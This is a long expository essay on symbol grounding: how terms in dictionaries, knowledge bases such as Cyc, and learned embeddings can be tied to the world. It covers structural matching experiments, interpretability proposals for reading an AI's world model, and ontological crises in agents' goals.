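|---|---|
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| tree | a big plant |
| plant | something like a tree |
| oak | a big tree |

No definition uses "oak", so removing it doesn't make any other word harder to learn. Repeating this step until every remaining word helps to define another leaves the kernel, which here is the other four words. The kernel contains two circles, one between "big" and "small" and one between "tree" and "plant". A reader who knows no word in a circle can't learn any of the circle's words from definitions alone. A grounding set therefore needs at least one word from every circle, and a minimal grounding set is the smallest such set. Here it has two words, such as "big" and "plant", and there are four possible choices.

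The kernel contains a core of words that depend only on one another, in this example "big" and "small". The remaining kernel words are called satellites. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), points out that the core alone is not a grounding set. A reader who knows only "big" and "small" can't learn "tree" or "plant".

Real dictionaries have too many circles to check by hand, and no known method finds the smallest set quickly for every graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues computed minimal sets for the two smaller dictionaries with optimization software, but several days of computing produced only nearly minimal sets for the two larger ones.

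| Dictionary | Words, first meanings only | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (approximate) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (approximate) |

In each case, fewer than 2 per cent of the words were enough to define the rest. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries, which are for people with limited English, meant to define everything using about 2,000 familiar words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that neither dictionary kept to this, because some definitions used other words and some words had no definition.

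There is no single list of the words a learner needs, because each dictionary has a very large number of minimal sets. Every set computed in the study included words from both the core and the satellites. On average, people learn core words earliest and use them most, followed by satellites and then the rest of the dictionary. Satellites are more concrete than either of the other groups. These differences are fairly small, and the study compared ratings of the words without yet analysing the words themselves.

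The study supports the hybrid model behind Harnad's zebra example, in which definitions build on words learned through experience. The model can also cover more abstract words. The German word "Schadenfreude", for example, means glee at another's misfortune. A person might learn "glee" from examples of gleeful people, "misfortune" partly from definitions, and "Schadenfreude" entirely from a definition that combines the two words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues doubted that anyone learns one minimal set of words and then learns the rest from a dictionary. They expected people to learn through both experience and definition throughout life, but thought that the first words must come from experience.

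### Readable definitions and logical ones

The study counts a word as learnable if the reader knows the words in its definition, whether or not the definition singles out the right things. In the invented dictionary, "oak" is defined as "a big tree", which fits a redwood equally well. The study therefore does not show that grounding 373 terms could fix the rest of a 25,000-term knowledge base.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues describe "apple" as defined by words such as "round red fruit". Read as a logical definition, this would make cherries apples and exclude green apples. People can still use the phrase because they have probably seen apples or can guess what sort of fruit needs a name. The definition reminds or guides a reader who already knows a great deal, but Beth's theorem applies only when the other terms determine exactly what the defined term refers to, without guessing.

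The graph also leaves out information that a logical definition would need. It treats each definition as an unordered collection of content words, so "big" and "not big" produce the same arrow. It uses only the most common meaning of a word for each part of speech, which removes nearly half of the Cambridge dictionary's 47,147 meanings. These simplifications made the computation manageable and do little harm to a study of the structure of dictionaries. But they mean the minimal sets show which words a reader could look up, and probably understate how many grounded terms a formal system would need.

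Armstrong could reply that an AI system trained on the internet also brings much knowledge to a definition, and may guess as well as a person does. That may be true, but the guess would then depend on what the system had learned elsewhere, and could go wrong wherever that differed from what people know.

### Photographs for WordNet's categories

WordNet, the last dictionary in the table, groups English words with the same meaning into sets and arranges the nouns by the relation "is a", as in "a coffee table is a table". It later became the basis for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs and the best-known attempt to tie a hand-built hierarchy to the world. ImageNet illustrates 21,841 of WordNet's concepts directly, with about 14 million images, rather than grounding a thousand or so words and relying on definitions for the rest.

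*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked. For each concept, the makers collected candidate images from several search engines, using related phrases and translations into other languages. Only about 10 per cent of such results are accurate, so paid workers checked them. A worker saw a concept such as "Burmese cat", its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of images, and clicked on each image that contained one. An image entered the collection if enough workers agreed.

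The labels connected terms in the hierarchy to photographs of the things they named. On its own, "a Burmese cat is a cat" gives only a necessary condition, and it would stay true if "Burmese cat" referred to Siamese cats. Photographs of Burmese cats rule out that reading, at least for a system that can generalize from them to cats it hasn't seen. As with Cyc, people who already understood the words connected them to the world, but here their labels could be used as training data for another system.

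Yang and colleagues then audited the 2,832 categories for people, mainly out of concern for fairness. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 as offensive or as sensitive, such as "orphan". Crowd workers rated how easily each of the other 1,239 brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored at least 4. The rest included "vegetarian", "policyholder" and "epidemiologist", which people can define but can't reliably recognize from a photograph.

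These categories still had photographs because search engines return the most distinctive images. A search for Bahamians, for example, returns photographs of people in traditional costume. The ratings are an imperfect guide to what a photograph can show. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because the word easily reminds people of a daughter they know. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the number of categories that photographs can ground may well be lower than 158.

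They also trained an image classifier on 143 of the 1,239 categories, with 700 training images for each. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on categories that scored at least 4 and 53.0 per cent on the others, so the ratings predicted its success only weakly. One of its best results was 89 per cent for "ancient", which in WordNet means a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the images showed ancient artifacts instead of people, because workers had approved them without checking the definition. The classifier had therefore learned to recognize something other than the class of people in WordNet's definition.

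"Bridegroom" had the opposite problem. WordNet has one entry for a man who has recently married and another for a man taking part in his own wedding. The classifier identified the first correctly only 40 per cent of the time, mainly because it confused the two. The written definitions distinguish the two senses in a way the photographs don't, so a system would need both definitions and photographs.

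Photographs help even less with terms like "policyholder". Someone could define it as a person who holds an insurance policy, but a photograph of a policy shows only a document. The document is a policy because of an agreement about who will pay whom, and people learn about such agreements by making them, relying on them and arguing over them.

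## Matching two sets of concepts by structure alone

Tying terms to the world with photographs takes a lot of human labour, and it fails for terms like "policyholder". In 1991, Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum suggested that a large enough knowledge base could do without such links. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) quotes their claim that the problem of genuine meaning "gets easier, not harder" as a knowledge base grows. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that if somebody renamed everything in Cyc G001, G002 and so on, people could use their knowledge of the world to work out each original name.

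McDermott had used names like these to show how little a single sentence tells anyone. Lenat and Feigenbaum were relying on the whole system of sentences, and on readers who already have concepts. Such readers would look for the best fit between the sentences and their own concepts, which already refer to things. The best evidence for Armstrong's proposal is that computers can sometimes find a fit like this between two systems that formed separately and share no labels.

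### How a pattern can identify its parts

Suppose someone rates how similar four things are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 10. A second person, who speaks an unknown language, rates the same four things under the names G1 to G4 and gives exactly the same numbers. The task is to match the first person's words to the G-names using only the ratings. There are 4! = 24 possible pairings. The table gives two possible sets of ratings, which differ in one number.

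| Pair | Symmetrical pattern | Irregular pattern |
|---|---|---|
| oak and elm | 9 | 9 |
| oak and rose | 5 | 5 |
| elm and rose | 5 | 4 |
| oak and rock | 1 | 1 |
| elm and rock | 1 | 1 |
| rose and rock | 2 | 2 |

In the symmetrical pattern, the two G-names with a similarity of 9 must be the oak and the elm. The name with a similarity of 5 to both of them must be the rose, and the remaining name must be the rock. But the oak and the elm have the same similarities to the other items, so two of the 24 pairings fit perfectly. In the irregular pattern, the oak is slightly more like the rose than the elm is, so only one pairing fits.

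In general, let X(i, j) be the similarity of items i and j in the first set, and let Y give the similarities in the second set. A pairing π sends each item i to a partner π(i). The best pairing is the one that makes the total mismatch as small as possible:

Σ (X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j)))², summed over all i and j.

The permutation argument doesn't rule out this kind of matching, because it depends on reinterpreting every relation, and here "similar" means the same thing in both sets. Similarity therefore serves as a grounded relation and plays part of the role that Lewis gave to natural properties.

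The method also depends on the two sides agreeing about details. If the second person thought the elm resembled the rose slightly more than the oak did, the 5 and the 4 in the irregular pattern would switch places. One pairing would still fit perfectly, but it would match "oak" with the elm.

### Simulated concepts

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the idea with an algorithm called ABSURDIST. It scores the support for matching each possible pair of items from 0 to 1, starting near 0.5. The score rises if the two items are at similar distances from other items that already seem to match, and it falls if either item also has strong support for a different match. After 4,000 rounds, any pair scoring above 0.55 counts as a match.

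For each trial, they placed points at random in a square to stand for one person's concepts. They copied the points to stand for a second person's concepts and shifted each copy slightly, since two people never know exactly the same things about a concept. The algorithm received only the distances within each set. With random shifts of 0.3 per cent, it matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, in 74 per cent of those with five, and in 92 per cent of those with 15. Larger systems were easier to match, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted, because each point's distances to the others formed a more distinctive pattern.

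With shifts of 0.6 per cent, the advantage in complete matches disappeared. The algorithm matched everything in 23 per cent of trials with three points and 17 per cent with 15. The result with 15 points is still far above chance, since a random guess would succeed about once in 1.3 trillion tries. But two people's ideas about mushrooms or weddings presumably differ by far more than 0.6 per cent.

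The results on outside help are the most relevant to Armstrong, because his AI system starts with some grounded terms. At the higher noise level, the algorithm matched 31 per cent of the points correctly in systems of 15. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one correct pair strong support from the start, as if both people had used the same word for it. If this had helped only that pair, accuracy could have risen to at most 35.6 per cent. It rose well above that, because the algorithm used the known pair to find others, and the extra benefit was generally greater in larger systems. They also let the algorithm compare the points' absolute positions, which stood for perceptible qualities such as size and brightness. In systems of ten, distances alone worked better than positions alone, but weighting the two equally worked best.

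Goldstone and Rogosky said that matching Joan's concept of mushrooms with John's doesn't reveal what either concept corresponds to in the world. The concepts of people on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth would match too, although the word "water" refers to a different liquid on each planet.

### Words, images and sounds

Real concepts are messier than points in a square. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) built one system of concepts from a huge collection of web text, another from about 9 million labelled photographs and a third from about 2 million short sound clips. For each system, they used an algorithm to turn every concept into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space. Concepts that occur in similar contexts, such as cats and dogs, end up close together.

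They scored a pairing by how well the similarities between concepts in one system correlated with the similarities between their counterparts in the other. They then generated up to 10,000 pairings at each level of accuracy and checked whether more accurate pairings scored higher. With all the concepts that text and images had in common, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.99. With only some of these concepts, the correlation rose with the number used, from 0.16 for 10 concepts to 0.67 for 30, 0.96 for 100 and 0.98 for 300.

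The mistakes also tended to be mild. Swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as pear and apple, reduced the score by 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for concepts of different kinds, such as pear and violin. If this held for a system trained on axioms, its terms might often refer to something close to what people intended. But the score is also least reliable for distinguishing similar concepts, and confusing those can be serious, as when a gardener mistakes a poisonous berry for an edible one.

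Two features of the study limit what it supports. First, Roads and Love showed that better pairings usually score higher, but they didn't search for the correct one. Some wrong pairings scored higher than the correct one. Using more concepts made these misleading pairings rarer, and adding the sound clips as a third system made them rarer still. But 59 concepts allow about 10⁸⁰ pairings, so even a tiny proportion of misleading ones could keep a search from finding the correct one.

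The second limitation is that the photographs came with labels from people or from software, and the image system recorded which labels appeared together. Both systems therefore contained the same concepts from the start. Roads and Love repeated part of the analysis with embeddings from a network trained on pixels alone, and the match remained fairly good. However, they still used one image for each category, and people had chosen the categories.

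Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, searched for the correct pairing between categories of photographs and their names. They used a vision model to compute the average embedding of the photographs in each category, and a language model to embed each category's name. Then they looked for the pairing that best preserved the distances between categories.

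With ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, a computer can check all 3,628,800 ways of matching the two sets. Guessing gets 10 per cent of the categories right on average, and most combinations of vision and language models did better. The best vision model, DINOv2, matched 80 per cent of the categories correctly with one language model on one collection of photographs, and 100 per cent with another language model on a second collection. This is striking because DINOv2 had learned from images without captions or category labels.

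However, the search had to find the best possible fit. In one comparison, the best-fitting pairing was correct for all ten categories, while three methods that usually found a worse fit averaged between 18.5 and 38 per cent correct. Armstrong's proposal relies on training to find the intended interpretation, but training usually finds a good solution, with no guarantee that it is the best.

Larger sets were harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues got accurate matches for many sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had used the correct pairing to select categories that both models represented similarly. So the results show that many concepts can be matched this way, but not that someone could pick 40 concepts in advance and expect success. On the larger sets, CLIP usually did best, but it had learned from captioned images and so wasn't independent of language.

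Schnaus and colleagues also had an algorithm sort unlabelled photographs into ten clusters, instead of using human categories, and then matched the clusters with the ten names. This classified at most 51.1 per cent of the photographs correctly, which is poor for an image classifier but well above the 10 per cent expected by chance. The experiment comes closest to what the proposal needs, since it linked words to pictures of the right things through structure alone. They warn that symmetrical patterns can still leave several equally good pairings, and they don't expect such matches for abstract concepts like freedom of speech.

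### Two models of text

Matching works much better when both systems come from text. Document search software often uses a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, but embeddings from different models usually can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network called vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into another's. They used a million training passages for each model, and the two sets had no passage in common.

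Training rewarded the translator for three main things: producing translations that a separate network found hard to distinguish from the second model's genuine embeddings, returning a passage to where it began when translated there and back, and keeping nearby passages close together. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of these rewards for a pair of models, the translator did no better than chance at finding the right passage.

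The researchers tested each translation by finding the closest genuine embedding among 8,192 candidates. When the two models were built on different underlying networks, the closest embedding belonged to the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Simpler methods got almost none right. But the translator needed plenty of data. For one pair of models, it was right 92 per cent of the time after training on a million embeddings from the first model, 81 per cent with 50,000, and 1 per cent with 10,000.

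The translator was also less reliable on data unlike its training data. It still did well on tweets for most pairs of models, but on medical records the score between differently built models ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Translations to or from CLIP's embeddings scored from zero to 72 per cent. The high scores therefore show that models of similar text have much the same structure, but not that this structure extends to subjects the translator hasn't encountered, or that either model's terms are connected to anything outside text.

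### Whether large models converge on one representation

Such matches may succeed for a general reason. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Similarly, photographs and sentences are different traces of one world, so a model that gets good enough at predicting either should recover the structure behind both.

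Part of their explanation resembles Armstrong's argument about axioms. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should narrow the range of representations a model can learn. They add that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that neural networks tend to favour simple solutions. If they are right, a language model would have some grounding in the visual world without having learned from images.

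For an idealized world, they also derived what the shared representation would be. The similarity of two events a and b would measure how much more often they occur together than chance predicts:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

For example, if rabbits and grass each appear in a tenth of all scenes, they would appear together in a hundredth by chance. If they appear together in a twentieth, the ratio is 5. Models of images and of text would learn the same similarities if each kind of data preserved every difference between events, but real data loses some of them. A caption can omit the colour of the grass, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that longer, more detailed captions made the two kinds of model agree better.

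Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from photographs on Wikipedia and their captions. For each photograph, they listed the photographs that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so about one neighbour in six appeared on both lists. They leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

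Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some common measures of similarity favour large models even when the representations being compared are unrelated. When embeddings are long lists of numbers and the sample is small, unrelated embeddings look similar by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to compare.

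To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model's data so that they no longer matched the other's, recalculated the similarity many times, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled results. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure then disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are near one another, but not about how near they are. For measures that compare lists of neighbours, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the length of the lists and n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, the expected score is 0.01, so a score of 0.16 would be low but not due to chance.

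This correction weakens the matching experiments less, because they compared their pairings with the correct ones, and inflated similarity scores can't make a wrong pairing right. But it gives some reason to doubt that matching will get steadily easier as models get larger. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the link between performance and agreement holds only for the measure based on neighbours.

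Two other critics question what the agreement means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the idea that they converge on reality. It argues that the statistics of events in the world are not a representation, so other representations cannot approach them. This seems mainly an objection to wording, because Huh and colleagues do specify a representation for their idealized world.

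*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that measures of this kind can't solve the disjunction problem, which is to explain how a representation can be about one thing and not also about whatever else sets it off. In the town where every tall green object is a tree, two robots could agree completely about which objects are alike, and their agreement wouldn't reveal whether either robot's concept was of trees or of tall green objects. Systems that learn from similar data can also agree because they make the same mistake.

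### From similarities to assertions

The proposal concerns the axioms in a knowledge base, which provide much less information for matching than these experiments had. An embedding gives a graded similarity for each of the 44,850 pairs among 300 concepts. In the mid-2000s, Cyc had 250,000 constants, which form about 31 billion pairs, but only about 2.2 million assertions, or roughly nine per constant. Its inference engine can derive many more assertions, but most pairs of constants still have no informative relation.

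If a knowledge base records only that each of ten kinds of tree is a tree, their names are interchangeable, and all 10! = 3,628,800 ways of matching them fit equally well. Calculating a graded similarity from the number of assertions that two terms share would give all ten the same similarities too. An assertion that oaks bear acorns would separate "oak" from the others and leave 9! = 362,880 possible matchings. A heavily interconnected part of Cyc might have only one perfect match, but terms with few assertions would often have several.

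A knowledge base has some advantages over an embedding. An embedding only places "oak" and "tree" close together, whereas `genls` puts one collection inside the other, which prevents the two from being swapped. Feng, Goldstone and Menkov (2005), in *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation*, extended ABSURDIST to use this kind of information. Their version handles several types of relation at once, directed or undirected, and saves computing time by exploiting the absence of links between some concepts.

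The earlier experiments used only one relation, similarity, which the researchers calculated in the same way for both systems. But if someone renames everything in a knowledge base, as Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined, relations such as "bears" and "is a kind of" lose their names too, and have to be matched along with "oak" and "acorn". Gaps can also make two knowledge bases harder to match. If one mentions acorns but not the diseases of elms, and the other does the opposite, their patterns differ even though they don't disagree about any fact.

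The closest test of Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim would be to match two knowledge graphs without any seed pairs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as the link "capital of" between Paris and France, and a seed pair is two entries already known to correspond. A fair test would hide the names of both things and relations, because shared names such as "Paris" would reveal which entries correspond. It would also need graphs that different people had compiled from different sources, since two versions of the same source would share its gaps and make matching look easier than it is.

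Armstrong's grounded terms could serve as seed pairs. But knowledge graphs are sets of sentences that people wrote, so even a perfect match between two of them would leave both dependent on those people for their reference. Matching could connect a knowledge base's terms to the world only if a system had learned the other set of concepts from the world, as with the clusters of photographs.

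## Matching a knowledge base to a world model the AI has learned

A world model is the representation of the world that an AI system has learned. If a system learned one from cameras or experiments, matching a knowledge base's terms to parts of that model could give the terms a link to the world that axioms alone don't provide. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested trying such a match with Cyc. His purpose, unlike Armstrong's, was to let people read what a powerful AI system believes.

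### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes expects future systems to store their common sense in an enormous unlabelled data structure. In one of his illustrations, it has ten million numbered nodes and a billion connections, each representing how strongly one node implies another. A connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody could tell this from the numbers.

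A tool for reading such a structure would need to link its nodes to something people can understand. Byrnes proposed paying Cycorp to make Cyc open source so that it could be used for this. He preferred Cyc to plain English because an English word can have dozens of senses, and he understood Cyc to have a separate term for each. Once researchers had linked Cyc's terms to nodes, they would check whether the system treated Cyc's assertions as true, such as the fact that air can pass through a screen door. He left open how they would do this.

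The check has to go through the linked nodes, because asking a chatbot in English whether trees are plants would only test how it uses the words. Going through the nodes also weakens the permutation argument. The connections between nodes are already in place, so most ways of rearranging the links would make the system reject some of Cyc's sentences.

Checking whether a constant's assertions come out true catches some wrong links more reliably than others. Suppose one of Cyc's constants, which have about nine assertions each, is linked to the wrong node. If each assertion still has a 50 per cent chance of coming out true, independently of the others, the mistake goes undetected about once in 500 times. If the node stands for something similar, and each chance is 90 per cent, the mistake goes undetected 39 per cent of the time. Linking "oak" to the node for elms is probably a mistake of the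 second kind. "Oaks bear acorns" would reveal it, unless "acorn" is linked to the node for elm seeds.

A failure could mean that a link is wrong, that the system has a false belief, or that Cyc contains an error. If nearly every sentence about oaks fails, the link for "oak" is probably wrong. If only one fails, the system and Cyc probably differ on a fact, and a system that has learned more than Cyc's writers knew should reject some of what they wrote. Byrnes saw a failure as a reason to investigate that area, which seems right.

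Commenters doubted that Cyc was worth the money. Byrnes had guessed that it would cost tens of millions of dollars, based on Cycorp's annual revenue of about $5 million. One commenter estimated $25 million and thought the money would achieve more if spent on existing language models, which researchers had already used to generate common-sense knowledge. As a cheap test, he suggested fine-tuning a model on the parts of Cyc that Cycorp had already released and using the result to estimate the value of the rest.

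Byrnes replied that he would welcome a good knowledge base however it was made, but he didn't see how an automatically generated one would get unambiguous labels such as "friend-in-the-Quaker-sense". He had assumed people would need to write hundreds of thousands of these labels, and said he would be pleasantly surprised if a program could do it.

His follow-up, *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, no longer depends on Cyc. It proposes funding teams to build or improve any open knowledge base of this kind, and perhaps to build a tool that matches its entries to the internal variables of a language model such as GPT-3. Byrnes expected a fuzzy match, in which one entry might correspond to several variables. In January 2026, he added a note to the original post that called it "terribly outdated in several respects" and referred readers to section 15.2.2.1 of his series on brain-like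 AI. The follow-up cites the same section for a better description and justification of the broader project.

Byrnes has also become more explicit about the obstacles to reading a learned world model. People might never understand some entries, such as a charismatic salesperson's many unspoken rules of thumb. If each entry takes careful study, researchers may be unable to get through millions of them. The system would also keep learning, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to update their analysis, while less careful competitors let theirs run.

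### Labels for learned features

Programs can now generate many labels, but these are less precise than Byrnes wanted. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In 2024, researchers used one to extract about 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and announced that they had found how the model represents millions of concepts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that many features may correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge, but that not all of them clearly do.

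Language models usually write the feature labels, and some are very vague. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) lists examples such as "references to fundamental concepts and basic knowledge". It also objects that the labeled features form a flat dictionary, which shows little about how they relate to one another. A knowledge base could supply those relations, because its terms are already arranged in a hierarchy.

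*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to label neurons in image networks using a knowledge base, in this case a hierarchy of about two million classes based on Wikipedia's categories. For each neuron, a program compared photographs that activated it with photographs that did not, and searched for a class that covered the first group but not the second. The researchers then tested the proposed label. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) applies the method at three depths of a network and uses measurements of image patches as background knowledge.

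The method still needed people to connect the photographs to the classes. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), the photographs came with lists of the objects in them, and a program linked each object's name to the class with exactly the same spelling, such as "door" to "door". The program can't determine from spelling alone whether "crane" means a bird or a machine.

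In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead trained features to match an ontology from the start. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The ontology had six relations: birth city, birth date, employer, university, major and work city. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,000 free features and one reserved slot for each relation, using labelled examples to teach it which slot to activate.

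In the middle of the network, the most active slot was the right one for every test question with familiar wording and for 91 per cent of those with new wording, compared with 17 per cent by guessing. The slots also affected the answers. When the researchers strengthened the "university" slot during a question about a birth date, the model answered "Wesleyan University". Changing the relation this way produced the exact answer for the new relation about 85 per cent of the time at the best setting in the main results, though the abstract gives 94.8 per cent.

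This is the most direct demonstration so far that researchers can attach knowledge-base terms to parts of a language model. But the result depended on the labels, since accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the reward for matching slots to relations. They acknowledge that their training created the one-to-one match, and that the model may not naturally organize its knowledge this way. The largest ontology they mention, used in a preliminary test, has 91 relations, while Cyc has hundreds of thousands of constants. Because the people were invented and had no actual birthplaces, the accuracy measures only agreement with a table.

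A model's own categories may differ from those in an ontology. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that the earlier language models BERT and ELMo had stable categories. Some matched familiar distinctions, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were absent from the standard human labels. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) doubts that a large language model uses an ontology in the strict sense, although its answers may imply categories like living organisms and inanimate objects.

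In another recent experiment, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used a language model's features to match terms across different knowledge bases. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, they had a model read each term in context, for example together with members of the class it names, and recorded which features the term activated. They gave more weight to rarer features. A feature active for n of the N terms gets a weight of log(N / (1 + n)), or zero if that is negative. Terms with the most similar weighted features count as a match.

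For instance, the method matched "trainstation" in one knowledge base to "RailwayStation" in another, mostly because of two features for railways and stations. Comparing the model's raw internal states instead had ranked a class for car engines first. The table compares the method, using the model Gemma-2-9B, with a simple comparison of spelling. A score of 1 means the right term always came first, and a method would score 0.5 if the right term always came second.

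| Terms to match | Spelling only | Language-model features |
|---|---|---|
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.936 | 0.976 |
| YAGO to Wikidata | 0.899 | 0.962 |
| Chinese terms to English ones | 0.230 | 0.754 |
| Mouse anatomy to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.886 |

The method needs no examples of correct matches, and the results are impressive for Chinese, where spelling hardly helps. In the first two rows, spelling alone accounts for most of the success. All four tests left the names in place, so they don't show that structure alone can identify a term, which Lenat and Feigenbaum had claimed of Cyc. The model could use what it had learned about those names from human text, so the method is a practical form of borrowed reference.

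### Goals that outlive a world model

Even a correct set of labels can go out of date, because a system that keeps learning may replace the concepts they describe. The risk is greatest if the system has a goal stated in its old concepts, since the goal may then lose its clear meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that believes in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, it no longer has a clear way to tell whether it has succeeded.

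De Blanc looked for a way to translate the goal rather than define it entirely in terms of the agent's sensor readings. Defining it that way would avoid the problem, since the possible readings stay the same, but he found this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and readings are only a proxy for that.

The old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁. The map φ translates each state of O₁ into a state of O₀, or into several with a probability for each. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of U over the old states φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

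To find φ, de Blanc also looked for a map in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, the agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc's program searched for the maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

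De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map the program found in ten runs, along with the value of each cell under de Blanc's goal and under a different goal, which is to stand in old cell 3.

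| New cell | Old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with de Blanc's goal should go to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal also carries over, but the map assigns half its value to the middle cell. The predictions are less accurate. An agent that moves right from new cell 3 arrives in new cell 4, but a prediction made through the old model gives that result a probability of only 36 per cent and the right end 50 per cent.

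De Blanc required the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. But he also assumed that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so they serve the same purpose as Armstrong's grounded terms. If the agent couldn't tell one end from the other and also lost track of which action was "left", a mirror-image map would fit equally well, and an agent using that map would go to the wrong end.

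He described the method as ad hoc and intended the paper as a starting point. The method works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. He left open how to handle continuous models and agents that gain new sensors.

### Diamonds after a change of physics

Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser is a similar problem on a much larger scale. The task is to describe a program, with unlimited computing power, that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. LessWrong's *ontology identification* explains that diamond is a convenient choice because it seems to have a precise definition, which avoids most of the other difficulties in stating a goal. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is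 any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons.

*Ontology identification* then supposes that the programmers gave the agent only the classical physics of 1900, in which atoms are basic objects. The real universe has nuclei and obeys quantum mechanics, so it isn't clear that the agent would produce any diamond.

When the agent's model of matter changes, the same things must still count as diamond. Suppose the programmers treated carbon as a basic kind of atom with 12 times the mass of hydrogen, and the agent then learns about nuclei. If it translates "carbon" as "nuclei with mass 12", it leaves out the roughly one carbon atom in a hundred that has an extra neutron, and it would have a reason to throw those atoms away. Translating "carbon" as "nuclei with six protons" would include them. Both translations fit nearly all the carbon the agent has encountered, so it needs some reason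 to choose the second.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. The first is that people may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be unknown particles beneath quarks. Even so, it seems there should be a way to tell an AI system what carbon is without mentioning quarks. The second is that people may know exactly what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the system's model. Byrnes's links were meant to overcome the second difficulty.

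Armstrong thought a knowledge base might help with such changes. At the end of his 2013 post, he suggested that a system could use its new concepts to reconstruct a model as close as possible to its old one. The idea has some merit because everyday facts often outlast scientific theories. For example, diamonds still scratched glass after protons were discovered. A translation that makes this false is probably wrong, and a large knowledge base could provide thousands of similar tests.

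Deciding what "close" means is difficult. Chemists once held that all atoms of an element have the same mass. The translation with mass 12 preserves that axiom, while the better translation makes it false. A system that tried to keep as many axioms as possible might choose either, depending on what else the knowledge base contained. It would need information that carbon's chemical behaviour matters more than its exact mass, and axioms don't usually include such priorities. Some old terms also have no good counterpart. People who believed that burning materials release phlogiston knew many true things about fire, but nothing in modern chemistry fits the word.

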